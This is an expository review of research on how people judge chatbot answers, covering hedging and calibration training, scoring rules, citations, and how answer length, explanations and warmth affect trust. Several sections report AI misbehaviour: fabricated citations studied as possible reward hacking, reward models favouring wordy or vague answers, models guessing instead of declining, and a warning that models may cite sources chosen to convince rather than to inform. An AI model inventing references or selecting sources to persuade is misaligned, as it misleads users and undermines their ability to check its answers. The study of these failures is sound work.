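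This fits the idea that models imitate the style of doubt but doesn't establish it. Bakhshi instructed the models to engage honestly with uncertainty, so some extra hesitancy was to be expected. An AI model did the annotation, and nobody checked whether the hesitant claims were more often wrong. The AI essays also had more genuine markers per sentence than essays by human non-experts.

A model can learn informative markers of certainty by imitation if its training text is designed to teach them. *It's All Training* (2026) presents SYNTH, a collection of artificial training text based on about 58,000 Wikipedia articles and other pages. Its reasoning traces, the working notes a model writes before its answer, use symbols to mark individual claims as certain or uncertain. For a fifth of the questions designed to teach facts, the right response is a refusal, a correction or a hedge.

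The researchers trained several small models on SYNTH, asked each one what it knew about 500 subjects from the articles, and checked each fact in the answers against Wikipedia. The largest model's average factual score was 0.50 when markers of certainty dominated the trace and 0.41 when markers of uncertainty did. The corresponding scores were 0.44 and 0.40 for a model with about 600 million parameters, 0.35 and 0.25 for one with about 350 million, and 0.17 in both cases for the smallest, with 56 million.

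The largest model also declined to answer for about 67% of subjects outside its training articles, compared with 20% of those inside. It had apparently learned something about the limits of its knowledge, not just a hesitant style. But the symbols appear in the working notes, so a user who saw only the answer would miss them. The difference between 0.50 and 0.41 is small, and a reader who saw only markers of certainty would still have to expect many unsupported claims.

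### Tying hedges to the model's confidence

A more direct approach is to measure how sure the model is and train it to express that in its answers. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024) argues that a model should express uncertainty in the wording of its answer, as people do when they talk, rather than as a separate score. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) presents a training method for this called Faithful Uncertainty Tuning.

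The method first estimates the model's confidence in a claim from repeated answers to the same question. It then converts that number into a hedging phrase, using a table based on research into how people understand such phrases. In one version, a second model works the hedge into the sentence, and in another, the hedge follows the claim. The researchers then train the original model on the hedged answers, aiming to change how it expresses its claims without changing which claims it makes. According to Cerda-Mardini and colleagues, the method made hedges better calibrated.

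Tao and colleagues tried something similar with Qwen3-8B. They had it answer 200 questions ten times each and sorted the questions into five levels by how much the answers varied. They then trained the model on sentences with matching levels of confidence. The AUROC of its hedges rose from 0.48 to 0.58 on new questions from the same hard collection, and from 0.50 to 0.73 on an easier one. Telling the untrained model to hedge when unsure gave 0.66 on the hard questions and 0.57 on the easier ones, so training beat prompting only on the easier ones.

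Both methods teach a model to report how consistent its answers are, but consistent answers can be false. A model that has learned a popular misconception will repeat it every time, and these methods would teach it to state the misconception without hedging.

### The quadratic score

Reinforcement learning can tie confidence to correctness directly. Suppose a model gives an answer and states a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. Let *c* be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The quadratic score, also known as the Brier score, is a penalty of

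(q − c)².

If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the average penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term doesn't depend on the stated confidence. The term before it is never negative and is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so the model gets the lowest average penalty by stating the true probability. Terranova and colleagues use this score to evaluate models and call it a proper scoring rule, the general name for scores with this property.

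For example, if an answer has a 70% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.21 for stating 70%, 0.25 for stating 50%, and 0.30 for stating 100%. Without the squaring, the penalty would be just the distance between *q* and *c*. The average penalty would then be 0.42 for stating 70% and only 0.30 for stating 100%, so the model would learn to exaggerate its confidence.

The penalty isn't enough by itself. A model could avoid it completely by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating a confidence of zero. Developers can prevent this by adding a point for each right answer:

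reward = c − (q − c)²,

which has an average of p² − (q − p)². The model now does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability.

The quadratic score also rewards a model for telling its good answers from its bad ones. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on each of 500 questions and a 30% chance on each of another 500. If it stated 60% every time, it would be perfectly calibrated overall, because 600 of its 1,000 answers would be right, but its stated confidence wouldn't help a user decide which answers to check. Its average penalty would be 0.24, compared with 0.15 if it stated 90% and 30%. If it hedged only on the harder 500, it would hedge on 350 of its 400 wrong answers and 150 of its 600 right ones, a likelihood ratio of 3.5.

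This only works if the training program has the right answers, and a chatbot that scores well on trivia may still misstate its confidence on, for example, a legal problem. The formula also requires a number, but chatbots mostly express confidence in words. To score a hedge, developers have to decide what number it stands for, and readers disagree about that. Tao and colleagues consider both 30% and 70% reasonable readings of "I believe the answer is apple".

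### Guessing or declining

A model expresses doubt most clearly by declining to answer. Sadi and colleagues cite Adam Kalai and colleagues, who argue that common tests discourage this. If a right answer earns a point, and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, even a guess with a 5% chance of being right raises the expected score. Training or selecting models for high scores on such tests therefore favours guessing.

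A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a wrong answer costs *k* points, a guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive only when

p > k / (1 + k).

With a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, as in the game with Marvin, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%. With a penalty of 3 points, the threshold is 75%.

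Models differ in how often they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. The firm defines a model's hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all the questions it failed to answer correctly, including those it declined to answer. This rate is above 50% for some models.

The share of a model's answers that are wrong depends on both its hallucination rate and how much it knows. Suppose two models each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly. One guesses on 60% of the rest, so it gives 24 wrong answers, which is 29% of all its answers. The other guesses on 5% of the rest and gives two wrong answers, about 3% of all its answers. An answer from the second model is much safer to accept, even if the two use identical wording. A user who switches chatbots therefore can't carry over what they have learned about unhedged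 answers.

### Do trained hedges help users?

Most of these studies either train a model to hedge or test how people react to hedges that the researchers wrote, but at least one has done both. In 2024, Elias Stengel-Eskin, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal published LACIE, a training method in which a second model acts as a listener who accepts or rejects each answer. The training favours right answers that the listener accepts and wrong answers that it rejects. It therefore penalises convincing wrong answers, which ordinary approval training would reward.

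Stengel-Eskin and colleagues then asked people to accept or reject the models' answers. After the models were trained, people accepted 47% fewer wrong answers and about as many right ones. The trained models hedged more when they were likely to be wrong, and also declined to answer more often. They sounded more authoritative, or gave more detail, when they were right, so hedging alone doesn't explain the improvement. The experiment used 2024 models and trivia questions whose correct answers the training program could look up.

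## Answers with citations

Some people trust an answer more because it shows sources, some ask the chatbot for sources when it hasn't given any, and some open the sources and read them. Of these, only asking for sources changes what the model writes.

### Trusting an answer because it shows sources

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each type ten questions of their own into a website. ChatGPT wrote the answers, the site cut them to three sentences at most, and participants rated their trust in each one from 1 to 10. The researchers randomly assigned each person to see zero, one or five citations. Each citation was a number in brackets, and its web address appeared only when the reader moved the mouse over it. Some participants got relevant addresses, which the site found by running a Google search on the answer, while others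 got random addresses from earlier participants' questions.

Trust averaged 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not statistically significant. After adjusting for age, politics and other characteristics, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points and random ones by about 0.13.

Readers hovered over a citation in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had one (9.77%). Over ten questions, 42% of the participants who saw citations hovered over at least one. The share was 58% among those who saw five citations and 25% among those who saw one, so more people checked the longer list, even though it didn't increase their trust. These figures overstate how many people checked the sources, because hovering shows only a web address, not the page itself.

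People tended to give lower trust ratings to answers they checked. This may be because checking lowered their trust, or because they checked answers they already doubted. People who uncovered a random link didn't trust the next few answers less.

The 0.27-point gap between relevant and random citations is hard to explain. Readers who never hovered over a citation saw the same bracketed numbers either way, so the gap should come entirely from the one answer in ten that people checked. Those answers would have had to score almost three points lower to produce it, but checked answers with random links averaged 7.55, only about 0.6 points below cited answers as a whole. The gap may instead reflect different people asking different questions in the two groups. The analysis also treated ten ratings from one person as if they came from ten people, which makes every difference look more certain than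 it is. The finding that citations raise trust has the same problem, but that effect is larger and fits what users have said in interviews.

There is some reason to trust cited answers, because a chatbot that cites web pages has usually searched the web. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared a Gemini model's answers with and without search, hiding the citations and letting visitors to a chatbot comparison site vote. Overall, the version with search got 143 votes and the version without got 156, with 245 ties. On factual lookups, though, voters preferred the version with search. The links could not have influenced the votes because they were hidden, though votes don't measure accuracy.

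A sign that a chatbot has searched helps a user choose between chatbots, but it helps much less in judging a single answer from a chatbot that always cites something. On Search Arena, the part of the site for chatbots with web search, even answers to simple factual questions averaged 5.7 citations. If nearly all answers have links, whether right or wrong, the likelihood ratio of having links is close to 1.

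### How often the source backs the claim

Zain Naboulsi's *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, from November 2026, collects some earlier figures. In a 2023 study, Walters and Wilder found that 55% of the works cited in GPT-3.5's academic answers were invented, compared with 18% in GPT-4's. Retrieval (looking up documents before answering) reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. Magesh and colleagues reported in 2025 that commercial legal research tools, which search a database of cases first, still hallucinated 17–33% of the time.

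When a tool retrieves real documents, it is more likely to cite a real source that doesn't support its claim than to invent a source. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) describes an audit of Microsoft Copilot before Taiwan's 2024 presidential election. Copilot mostly cited professional news outlets and rarely returned deliberate disinformation, but it misattributed or wrongly summarised many of the articles, and its links were often broken. In another study that Yang reviews, 21 expert users of AI search tools commonly found misrepresented sources and claims with no citation.

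Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SciArena*, read 100 answers about scientific literature that researchers had voted against. They chose comparisons where both answers were poor or where one of the best models had lost. Conflict between the answer and the paper it cited was again a problem, and was one of the five most common kinds of failure.

A citation can also support a claim without having been its source. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) mentions a 2026 study by Dassen and colleagues in which up to 57% of the citations in retrieval systems were added after the model had written its answer. Such a citation may still support the claim, but a search for pages that match an answer will tend to find pages that agree with it. Ding and colleagues produced their "relevant" citations this way.

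These audits cover different kinds of errors, from invented works to misread articles, so their results don't combine into one error rate. Most also tested systems from 2025 or earlier. But the Copilot audit shows that a chatbot can find a good source and still misreport it.

### What voters reward

Search Arena also shows what a model could learn about citations from public votes. Between March and May 2025, visitors put their own questions to two unnamed chatbots with web search and voted for the answer they preferred. Miroyan and colleagues analysed more than 12,000 votes with the same kind of formula reward models use, adding features such as the length of each answer. A positive coefficient means voters tended to pick the answer with more of that feature.

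The coefficient for the number of citations was 0.209. To see whether citation quality mattered, the researchers ran an AI pipeline on about 800 conversations. The pipeline split each answer into claims, fetched the cited pages, and classified each page as supporting the claim, contradicting it, or irrelevant.

Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27. In either case, a one-unit lead on the study's standardised scale would raise the chance of winning from 50% to 57%. Contradicting citations had no statistically significant effect.

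Miroyan and colleagues suspect that the mere presence of citations influences users. Voters may also have liked thorough answers, which make more claims and so tend to collect more citations, both supporting and irrelevant. Many of the irrelevant citations were also nearly relevant. For example, the model had cited a loosely related page or drawn an inference that went slightly beyond the text. The analysis is correlational, so it can't separate these explanations.

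A reward model that learned these patterns would score an answer with an irrelevant citation almost as highly as one with a supporting citation.

With the number of citations held constant, voters also slightly favored answers that cited technology sites, community blogs or social media, and slightly disfavored those that cited Wikipedia. Miroyan and colleagues looked at some of the losing answers and suggest that the Wikipedia articles were too broad for the question, or out of date for questions about recent events, so the result doesn't necessarily mean that voters distrust Wikipedia.

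Yang used the same votes to test whether people reward reputable news outlets. In 1,534 comparisons where both answers cited news, neither the quality of the outlets nor their political leaning had a significant effect on the vote. This is weak evidence that voters don't care, because the chatbots seldom cited low-quality outlets. Still, the result doesn't suggest that training on public votes would teach a model to prefer better outlets.

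### When the voters are researchers

Zhao and colleagues ran a similar comparison site for questions about scientific literature and got a different result. Their first 102 voters were researchers who had each written at least two peer-reviewed papers and took an hour of training before voting. The site gave both models in a comparison the same passages from papers and prompted them for plain text so that bold type and bullet points wouldn't influence the vote.

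| Feature of the answer | Search Arena (public) | SciArena (researchers) |
|---|---|---|
| More citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| More supporting citations | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| More irrelevant citations | 0.27 | −0.154, counted together with contradicting ones |
| More contradicting citations | No significant effect | Counted with irrelevant ones |
| Greater length | 0.334 | 0.141 |

The researchers rewarded citations that supported the claim and penalised those that didn't, by about the same amount. The number of citations barely mattered.

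In August 2026, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, re-analysed 12,249 of the SciArena votes and separated the number of citations from their variety. They measured variety with the Shannon diversity index:

diversity = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of the answer's citations that go to source *i*. An answer that cites a single paper four times scores 0. An answer that cites four papers once each scores 2, and so does an answer that cites the same four papers twice each.

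With other features held constant, a one-standard-deviation lead in the variety of papers cited raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points, while the same lead in the number of citations lowered it by 3.5 points. Researchers therefore tended to prefer an answer that cited four papers once each to one that cited the same four twice each.

This also explains why the same votes give a slightly positive coefficient for citation count in Zhao and colleagues' analysis and a negative effect in Hou and colleagues'. More citations usually bring in more sources, which researchers like. When the variety of sources is held constant, extra citations mostly repeat sources that the answer has already cited and clutter the text.

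The two analyses use the same votes, so they aren't independent evidence. Hou and colleagues also examined 169 comparisons from another collection, ResearchQA, in which annotators who had or were close to finishing a PhD judged answers in their fields. The pattern was the same but the effects were larger, at 11.7 points for variety and −6.5 for number. An answer's chance of winning also fell by 10.1 points for each standard deviation of mismatch between the citation numbers in its text and its reference list. But the sample is small, and all the comparisons involved the same two models.

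Several differences could explain why researchers penalised irrelevant citations and the public didn't. A researcher may know the cited papers and recognise a bad match without opening anything. The researchers could also consult the sources, and SciArena's voters had been trained for the task. The sites themselves differ too. SciArena gave both models identical passages, so neither could win by finding better pages. Zhao and colleagues also put irrelevant and contradicting citations into one category, so contradictions may account for some of the penalty. A study would have to show the same answers to experts and laypeople, with and without the sources, to separate the effect of expertise from that of access to the sources.

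Better voters may not be enough to improve the reward model, because it still can't check a citation without seeing the cited paper. It can only learn what unsupported citations tend to look like.

### Asking for sources

Users usually ask a chatbot for its sources to check its answer. Naboulsi tested how this request affects models that can't look anything up.

He used twelve checkpoints, or saved versions, from three families of open-weight models: Llama 3.1 in two sizes, and OLMo 2. Each family had a base model, a version trained by imitation, a version trained further with direct preference optimisation, and a final release. The 900 questions covered US federal case law, academic research and medicine. A third were about well-known works and a third were about real but rarely cited ones. The rest were about things that don't exist, so any citation in reply had to be false.

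Every model answered every question under four prompts:

- The neutral prompt contained only the question.
- The citation prompt asked for at least two academic citations.
- The length prompt asked for a thorough answer, about as long as the citation prompt would produce, and didn't mention sources.
- The uncertainty prompt told the model that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation.

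Naboulsi's software extracted 40,840 citations from the 43,200 answers and looked them up in scholarly and legal databases. An AI checker with web search then reviewed the ones the databases couldn't confirm. An answer counted as fabricated if at least one of its citations was fabricated. An answer without citations counted as honest.

| Estimated share of answers with a fabricated citation | Neutral prompt | Citation prompt |
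|---|---|---|
| Post-trained models (12 checkpoints) | 34.2% | 73.7% |
| Base models (12 checkpoints) | 9.0% | 0.8% |
| Post-trained models (15 checkpoints) | 35.2% | 74.9% |
| Base models (15 checkpoints) | 11.9% | 10.1% |

Asking for citations more than doubled the share of post-trained models' answers that contained an invented citation. The share fell for base models because they rarely cited anything and mostly stopped citing altogether when asked to. Across all four prompts, 5.3% of the answers from OLMo 2's base model contained a citation, compared with 76.3% for the final release.

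Naboulsi later added three more checkpoints, and the fall among base models nearly disappeared because of one of them, the base version of Qwen2.5-72B. It went from 47.8% to 71.7% when asked for citations, much like a post-trained model, and Naboulsi doesn't know why. The rise among post-trained models hardly changed.

Longer answers have more room for citations, so the length prompt served as a control. With that prompt, 45.5% of the post-trained models' answers contained fabricated citations, about 28 percentage points less than with the citation prompt. Asking for sources therefore had a large effect beyond that of length.

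These figures include a correction. The original plan counted any citation with a database match as real, but when Naboulsi checked 20 such citations by hand, only 12 were real. He then had the AI checker re-examine 6,852 of the matched citations. Without the correction, the post-trained models' rate under the citation prompt would be 57.2% instead of 73.7%, and the gap between the citation and length prompts would be about 13 points instead of 28. The direction of every main result is the same with or without the correction.

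Part of the rise occurs because the study counts answers that contain at least one invented citation. If each citation independently has a 40% chance of being invented, the chance that an answer contains a fabrication rises from 40% with one citation to 64% with two, even though the model is no less reliable about each reference. When Naboulsi adjusted for the number of citations, the effect of the request shrank a good deal but didn't disappear.

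Current chatbots are likely to invent citations far less often than this. The models tested were small or mid-sized and had no web search, and two-thirds of the questions were about obscure or non-existent works. The result is most relevant when a chatbot answers from memory, or when its search finds nothing and the user insists on a source.

Users who make clear that "I don't have a source" is an acceptable reply may at least get fewer references to check. Under the uncertainty prompt, 31.9% of answers contained a citation, compared with 66.6% under the citation prompt.

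### Where invented citations come from

The biggest rise in fabricated citations came during imitation training, before the models started learning from preferences, which suggests that approval training is not mainly responsible for fabrication. Compared with the base models, the odds of a fabricated citation were about 10 times as high after imitation and 17 times as high after preference optimisation, and they stayed at 17 in the final releases. These figures are uncertain enough that the increase from 10 to 17 may not be real.

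Imitation alone could produce this pattern. As with hedges, example answers can teach a model what references look like, but not which works it remembers well enough to cite.

Naboulsi also predicted that if models invent citations because training rewards it, fabrication should grow fastest on questions about obscure works, where an honest answer is hard to give and a fake is hard to spot. With twelve checkpoints, fabrication rose about as steeply on these questions as on those about famous works, but that test was too small to be conclusive. In a better test with fifteen checkpoints, it rose slightly less steeply on the questions about obscure works, which counts against the prediction.

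To test which kind of answer a careless judge would reward, Naboulsi built a simple program that scored answers only on the number and format of their citations and on how plausible the author names and the journals or courts looked. The program had no information about whether the cited works existed. Naboulsi trained it on answers from the Llama models, then used it to compare pairs of answers from OLMo 2. It scored the post-trained model's answer higher than the base model's in 85.8% of pairs.

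Almost all of this preference came from the number of citations. Among pairs with equal numbers, the figure fell to 51.6%. Most of those pairs were ties, and the program favoured the post-trained answer in 38 of the 48 that weren't. So convincing author names and neat formatting made very little difference when the numbers were equal.

The program didn't learn from people's votes, so it can't show that real reward models behave this way. Search Arena provides some of the missing evidence, since its voters favoured answers with more citations. But Hou and colleagues found the opposite preference in a real reward model, Skywork-Critic-70B, which was trained specifically to judge answers. On the SciArena comparisons, with variety held constant, a one-standard-deviation lead in the number of citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 12.8 points.

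Instruction-following alone could explain Naboulsi's main result, without any reward for fake references. Post-trained models follow instructions, and a model that can't look up sources can only meet a request for two citations by recalling them or making them up. The length prompt rules out wordiness as the explanation, but not instruction-following. Naboulsi accepts this and answers his title's question with "possibly, but not proven." To settle it, a researcher would have to change the reward during training and see whether fabrication changes.

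The user gets an invented source either way, but the developer's remedy depends on the cause. If training rewards references that nobody has checked, developers need to check them. If the cause is obedience, they also need to teach the model that it may turn down a request it can't fulfil.

The measurements have other weaknesses. Naboulsi labelled all the hand-checked citations himself, so nobody knows how often a second person would have agreed. In a sample of 150 citations chosen to include many fakes, his automated procedure caught 78% of the fabrications, and 78% of the citations it labelled fabricated were fake. Partway through the study, the AI checker also became more likely to label citations fabricated. Naboulsi found no sign that this affected the comparison between training stages, but the percentages are approximate. The study included no closed models such as ChatGPT or Claude.

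The study's most important gap for readers is that it didn't record whether the answers were right, so its results can't be used to calculate the likelihood ratio of a fabricated citation as a sign of a wrong answer. A model may state a fact correctly and invent the reference for it. A reader who finds an invented source has no evidence from it and good reason to look elsewhere, but the claim may still be true. The study also couldn't measure unsupported citations, because the AI checker never assigned a citation to that category.

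Another experiment suggests that developers could detect fabricated citations. Naboulsi trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of an 8-billion-parameter model, recorded as the model wrote each citation. On new questions, the classifier separated invented citations from real ones with an AUROC of 0.89. This means a model can contain information about which references are fake even when nothing in its answer reveals it, though it doesn't prove that the model "knows" it is inventing them. A classifier trained on general true and false statements did no better than chance on citations.

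### AI judges and invented authority

If the AI models that compare answers in place of people accept any reference that looks scholarly, they will pass that weakness on to the models they help train.

An early reason to worry came from *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), in which Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues altered a model's answers and had a GPT-4-era judge score them again. A sarcastic tone lowered the model's score by 96%, while changing an important fact in each answer lowered it by only 13%. They did not test citations.

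To test citations directly, Hou and colleagues damaged the reference list of one answer in each pair of ResearchQA answers, then asked four open-weight AI judges to choose again without looking anything up. Scrambling the words in the cited titles or changing the publication years made all four judges less likely to choose that answer, by 6 to 20 percentage points.

It is less clear that the judges were detecting falsehood. They penalised wrong years in the past more than wrong years in the future, although a paper cannot come from the future. Perhaps they disliked references that looked old. Swapping web addresses between references, which would send a reader to the wrong page, made little difference. Unlike the human annotators, the judges did not significantly penalise mismatches between the text and the reference list.

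Khurana and colleagues studied how models respond to a claim that comes with a citation. They paired true and false claims with real and invented references to create about 220,000 prompts in general knowledge, science, law and medicine. They tested seven models on all or some of these prompts, and another AI model checked the responses for errors.

An invented citation increased errors on true claims in all seven models, by 3 to 22 percentage points. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the error rate rose from 32% to 47%. On false claims, invented citations reduced errors by 6.5 to 14 points in Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT 5.4 mini and Llama 3.1 8B. They increased errors by up to 4.6 points in two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini, and made no significant difference in DeepSeek V3.2.

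Fake citations made the Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini slightly more likely to accept false claims, which is consistent with deference to authority. Claude, GPT and Llama seem to have become more likely to reject any claim with a citation attached, making them more accurate on false claims but less accurate on true ones. This interpretation assumes that their errors on true claims were mostly rejections. The journal's supposed prestige made almost no difference to any of the models.

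Real citations also increased errors on true claims in six of the seven models, so the invented ones weren't the only problem. But some of the real references were unrelated to the claim. For general knowledge, where the errors were worst, Khurana and colleagues had no matching sources, so they used references from the other three subjects. The models were also responding to claims in a prompt rather than choosing between two answers, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about AI judges.

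An AI judge can disagree with human experts for many other reasons. Zhao and colleagues tested AI judges on 2,000 SciArena comparisons. The best one, OpenAI's o3, agreed with the human vote 65.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When a second researcher repeated a sample of the human judgements, the two researchers agreed 82% of the time.

### Sources chosen because they convince

Even a reader who opens every citation can't see which sources the model left out.

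In 2021, OpenAI researchers introduced WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that searched the web and quoted pages in support of its answers. The quotations were meant to let human raters judge an answer without researching the question themselves. The researchers warned that a capable enough model trained on these raters' preferences would pick sources that people find convincing, even if those sources didn't fairly represent the evidence.

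Selective citation would be harder to catch than fabrication. Suppose ten studies have tested a supplement and two found a benefit. An answer could cite only those two, accurately and with working links, and still mislead. A reader who opened both would find the claims supported and might reasonably trust the answer more. An automatic check of whether each page supports its claim would also pass the answer.

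None of the voting studies tested whether models had searched selectively. Search Arena's pipeline compared each claim with the page cited for it, and SciArena gave both models the same passages, so neither could have detected it. The researchers' preference for varied sources might discourage an answer that leans on one convenient paper. But the Shannon index measures only how evenly an answer spreads its citations, so ten papers that all agree get the same score as ten that represent both sides.

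## Length, explanations and warmth

Answers with citations tend to be longer than answers without them, and the citations usually support an explanation. Length, explanations and a friendly tone can each raise a reader's trust even without citations. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper about the French government's chatbot comparison site, warns that voters may favour longer, more confident or more conversational answers even when the information is no better. The paper offers this only as a caution, but other researchers have measured these effects.

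### Length

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked 179 Americans to estimate the chance that a model's answer to an exam or trivia question was right. Older models from OpenAI and Google had explained each answer at three lengths. The long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest, at about nine words, gave only the answer and a level of confidence.

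People thought an answer was more likely to be right when its explanation was longer, but the extra words didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their estimates had an AUROC of 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest, a difference small enough to be chance. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

Length couldn't have helped in this experiment, because the researchers varied it independently of whether the answer was right. It may help in ordinary use. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, looked at five models' answers to factual and medical questions and found that the error rate was roughly 0.32 percentage points lower for every 100 extra characters. An answer about a hundred words longer than another would therefore be roughly 2 points less likely to be wrong. People who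 trust longer answers are right about the direction, but the difference is so small that length is almost useless as a cue.

Training can make length an even weaker sign of reliability. In the preference data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examines, the answers people chose were only slightly longer on average than the ones they rejected. But *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work by Eisenstein and colleagues in which RLHF greatly amplified a slight preference for longer answers. The same process made quotations almost universal in the invented quotation example, where they earned a small, steady reward.

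Reward models can also exaggerate what people like. For *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues had a model rewrite answers to strengthen one feature at a time while keeping the rest as similar as possible. Reward models and AI judges chose the wordier version 60.1% of the time. The researchers also tested list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness, and had three people judge each of 100 pairs per feature. On average, the features correlated at +0.36 with a strong reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. A chatbot trained on that model's scores could become wordier and vaguer than people would like.

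Some newer reward models are biased against long answers instead. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models a correct and an incorrect solution to school maths problems, both under 200 words on average. They then padded the correct solution to an average of 477 words. The oldest reward model did no better than chance on the original pairs but usually chose the correct solution once it was padded, so it was mostly responding to length. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers, became less likely to choose the correct solution when it was padded.

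Fein and colleagues reduced both biases by removing the part of each model's internal activations that distinguished long answers from short ones. Cruder corrections can do harm. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a study by Bu and colleagues in which two ways of reducing length bias more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people wanted the longer answer.

Depending on the reward model, training may therefore lengthen or shorten a chatbot's answers. If it changes the length of right and wrong answers alike, length becomes a weaker cue to whether an answer is right. Someone used to human writing, where a long, detailed reply takes effort, might trust every answer from a wordy chatbot too much. None of these studies found that training had reversed the cue by making longer answers more likely to be wrong.

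### Explanations

An explanation gives readers something to assess besides the answer itself. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) describes a June 2024 study in which 16 people thought aloud as they used ChatGPT to answer three questions each. One participant said that the more ChatGPT explained, the more they could rely on its answer. ChatGPT's first reply was wrong in 13 of the 48 tasks, and participants ended up agreeing with the wrong answer in nine of them. Their confidence in those nine averaged 6.15 out of 7, slightly higher than the 5.97 average when they agreed with a correct answer.

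The researchers then ran a controlled experiment in which 308 people answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions with help from a fictional AI system called Theta. Theta was right half the time. Some of its answers came with a paragraph of explanation, and others were a single sentence. The table covers answers without sources.

| | Answer only | Answer with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with right answers | 67.2% | 78.2% |
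| Agreed with wrong answers | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Rating of the justification, right answers (1–7) | 2.58 | 5.52 |
| Rating of the justification, wrong answers (1–7) | 2.81 | 5.51 |
| Had a follow-up question, right answers | 71.4% | 28.2% |
| Had a follow-up question, wrong answers | 65.3% | 27.6% |

People rated the explanations of right and wrong answers almost identically. The explanations also satisfied their curiosity equally well in both cases, although a follow-up question might have exposed a mistake.

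Explanations didn't make people less accurate overall. Agreement rose by 11 points for right answers and by 4.6 for wrong ones, so participants' accuracy across the two went from 44.5% to 47.7%. That gain may be due to chance, since the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant. Agreement with wrong answers is high in the first column because Kim and colleagues picked questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong. Theta's wrong answers therefore often matched what participants already believed.

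Most chatbots explain their answers by default, so the presence of an explanation is almost no help in judging whether an answer is right. Its content could help more, but people seem to learn little from it. When Steyvers and colleagues showed a separate group the models' ordinary explanations, the group's estimates of whether answers were right had an AUROC of about 0.6, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal probabilities on the same questions. The explanations therefore left out much of the information the models had about which answers were doubtful.

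Participants in the multiple-choice experiments also chose an answer themselves. When they overruled the model, its answer had been right only 39% of the time, compared with roughly half the time overall, so their suspicions had some basis. But the answers they chose instead were right even less often, 33% of the time.

### Explanations that contradict themselves

A contradiction is one of the few faults in an explanation that a reader can spot without knowing the subject. In the think-aloud study, ChatGPT wrote that Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo and also that each city had hosted them twice. People who noticed such contradictions often asked more questions.

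Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and none of the 12 for right answers did. In one, Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself, but they still did so 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent.

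The contradictory explanations all came from three questions, which may have been easier for other reasons. Kim and colleagues also got the explanations by asking ChatGPT why a given answer was correct, even when that answer was wrong. Explanations may be more consistent when a chatbot makes the mistake on its own.

In this small sample, every contradiction came with a wrong answer, but a consistent explanation was only weak evidence that the answer was right. Explanations were consistent for 9 of the 12 wrong answers and all 12 right ones, which gives a likelihood ratio for error of 0.75. If a system is wrong half the time, a consistent explanation lowers the chance of an error only from 50% to 43%.

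Training on approval could remove the contradictions that warn readers of a wrong answer, since it made the model's arguments more consistent in Wen and colleagues' disputed experiment. Readers who take a coherent explanation as a good sign would then trust wrong answers more often.

Vagueness could have a similar effect, because it gives a reader fewer specific claims to check. Bharadwaj and colleagues compared answers that made a few specific claims with answers that made many general ones. Reward models and people disagreed on more than half of these pairs, and the reward models favoured the vague answer more often than people did. The researchers suggest that vague claims may escape penalties in training data because they are hard to prove false.

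Many chatbots can also display the reasoning that comes before an answer, or a summary of it. Kim and colleagues use "explanation" to mean a case for why the answer is correct, which may not describe how the model arrived at it. Displayed reasoning looks like a record of that process, so readers may give it more weight than an explanation. It is also long, and length alone would probably raise their confidence. But it gives careful readers more places to find a contradiction, and it can contain signs of doubt that the final answer lacks, as the SYNTH models' working notes did. These are inferences from experiments on ordinary explanations, and people may respond to displayed reasoning differently.

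### Warmth

A warm answer suggests good intentions through friendly wording, sympathy or encouragement. Good intentions are a reason to trust a person who might otherwise lie, but they are little help in judging whether a chatbot has made a mistake.

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) tested whether warmth makes people accept more answers. In the experiment, 199 people answered six difficult multiple-choice questions, such as which single man-eating animal had killed the most people. A chatbot based on GPT-4.1 suggested an answer to each, three right and three wrong. Roughly half of the participants saw a warm version of the same answers, which opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and emotional words, and closed with a cheerful offer to explore the topic further. Participants could question the chatbot, search the web or use other AI tools, and a browser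 extension recorded the pages they visited.

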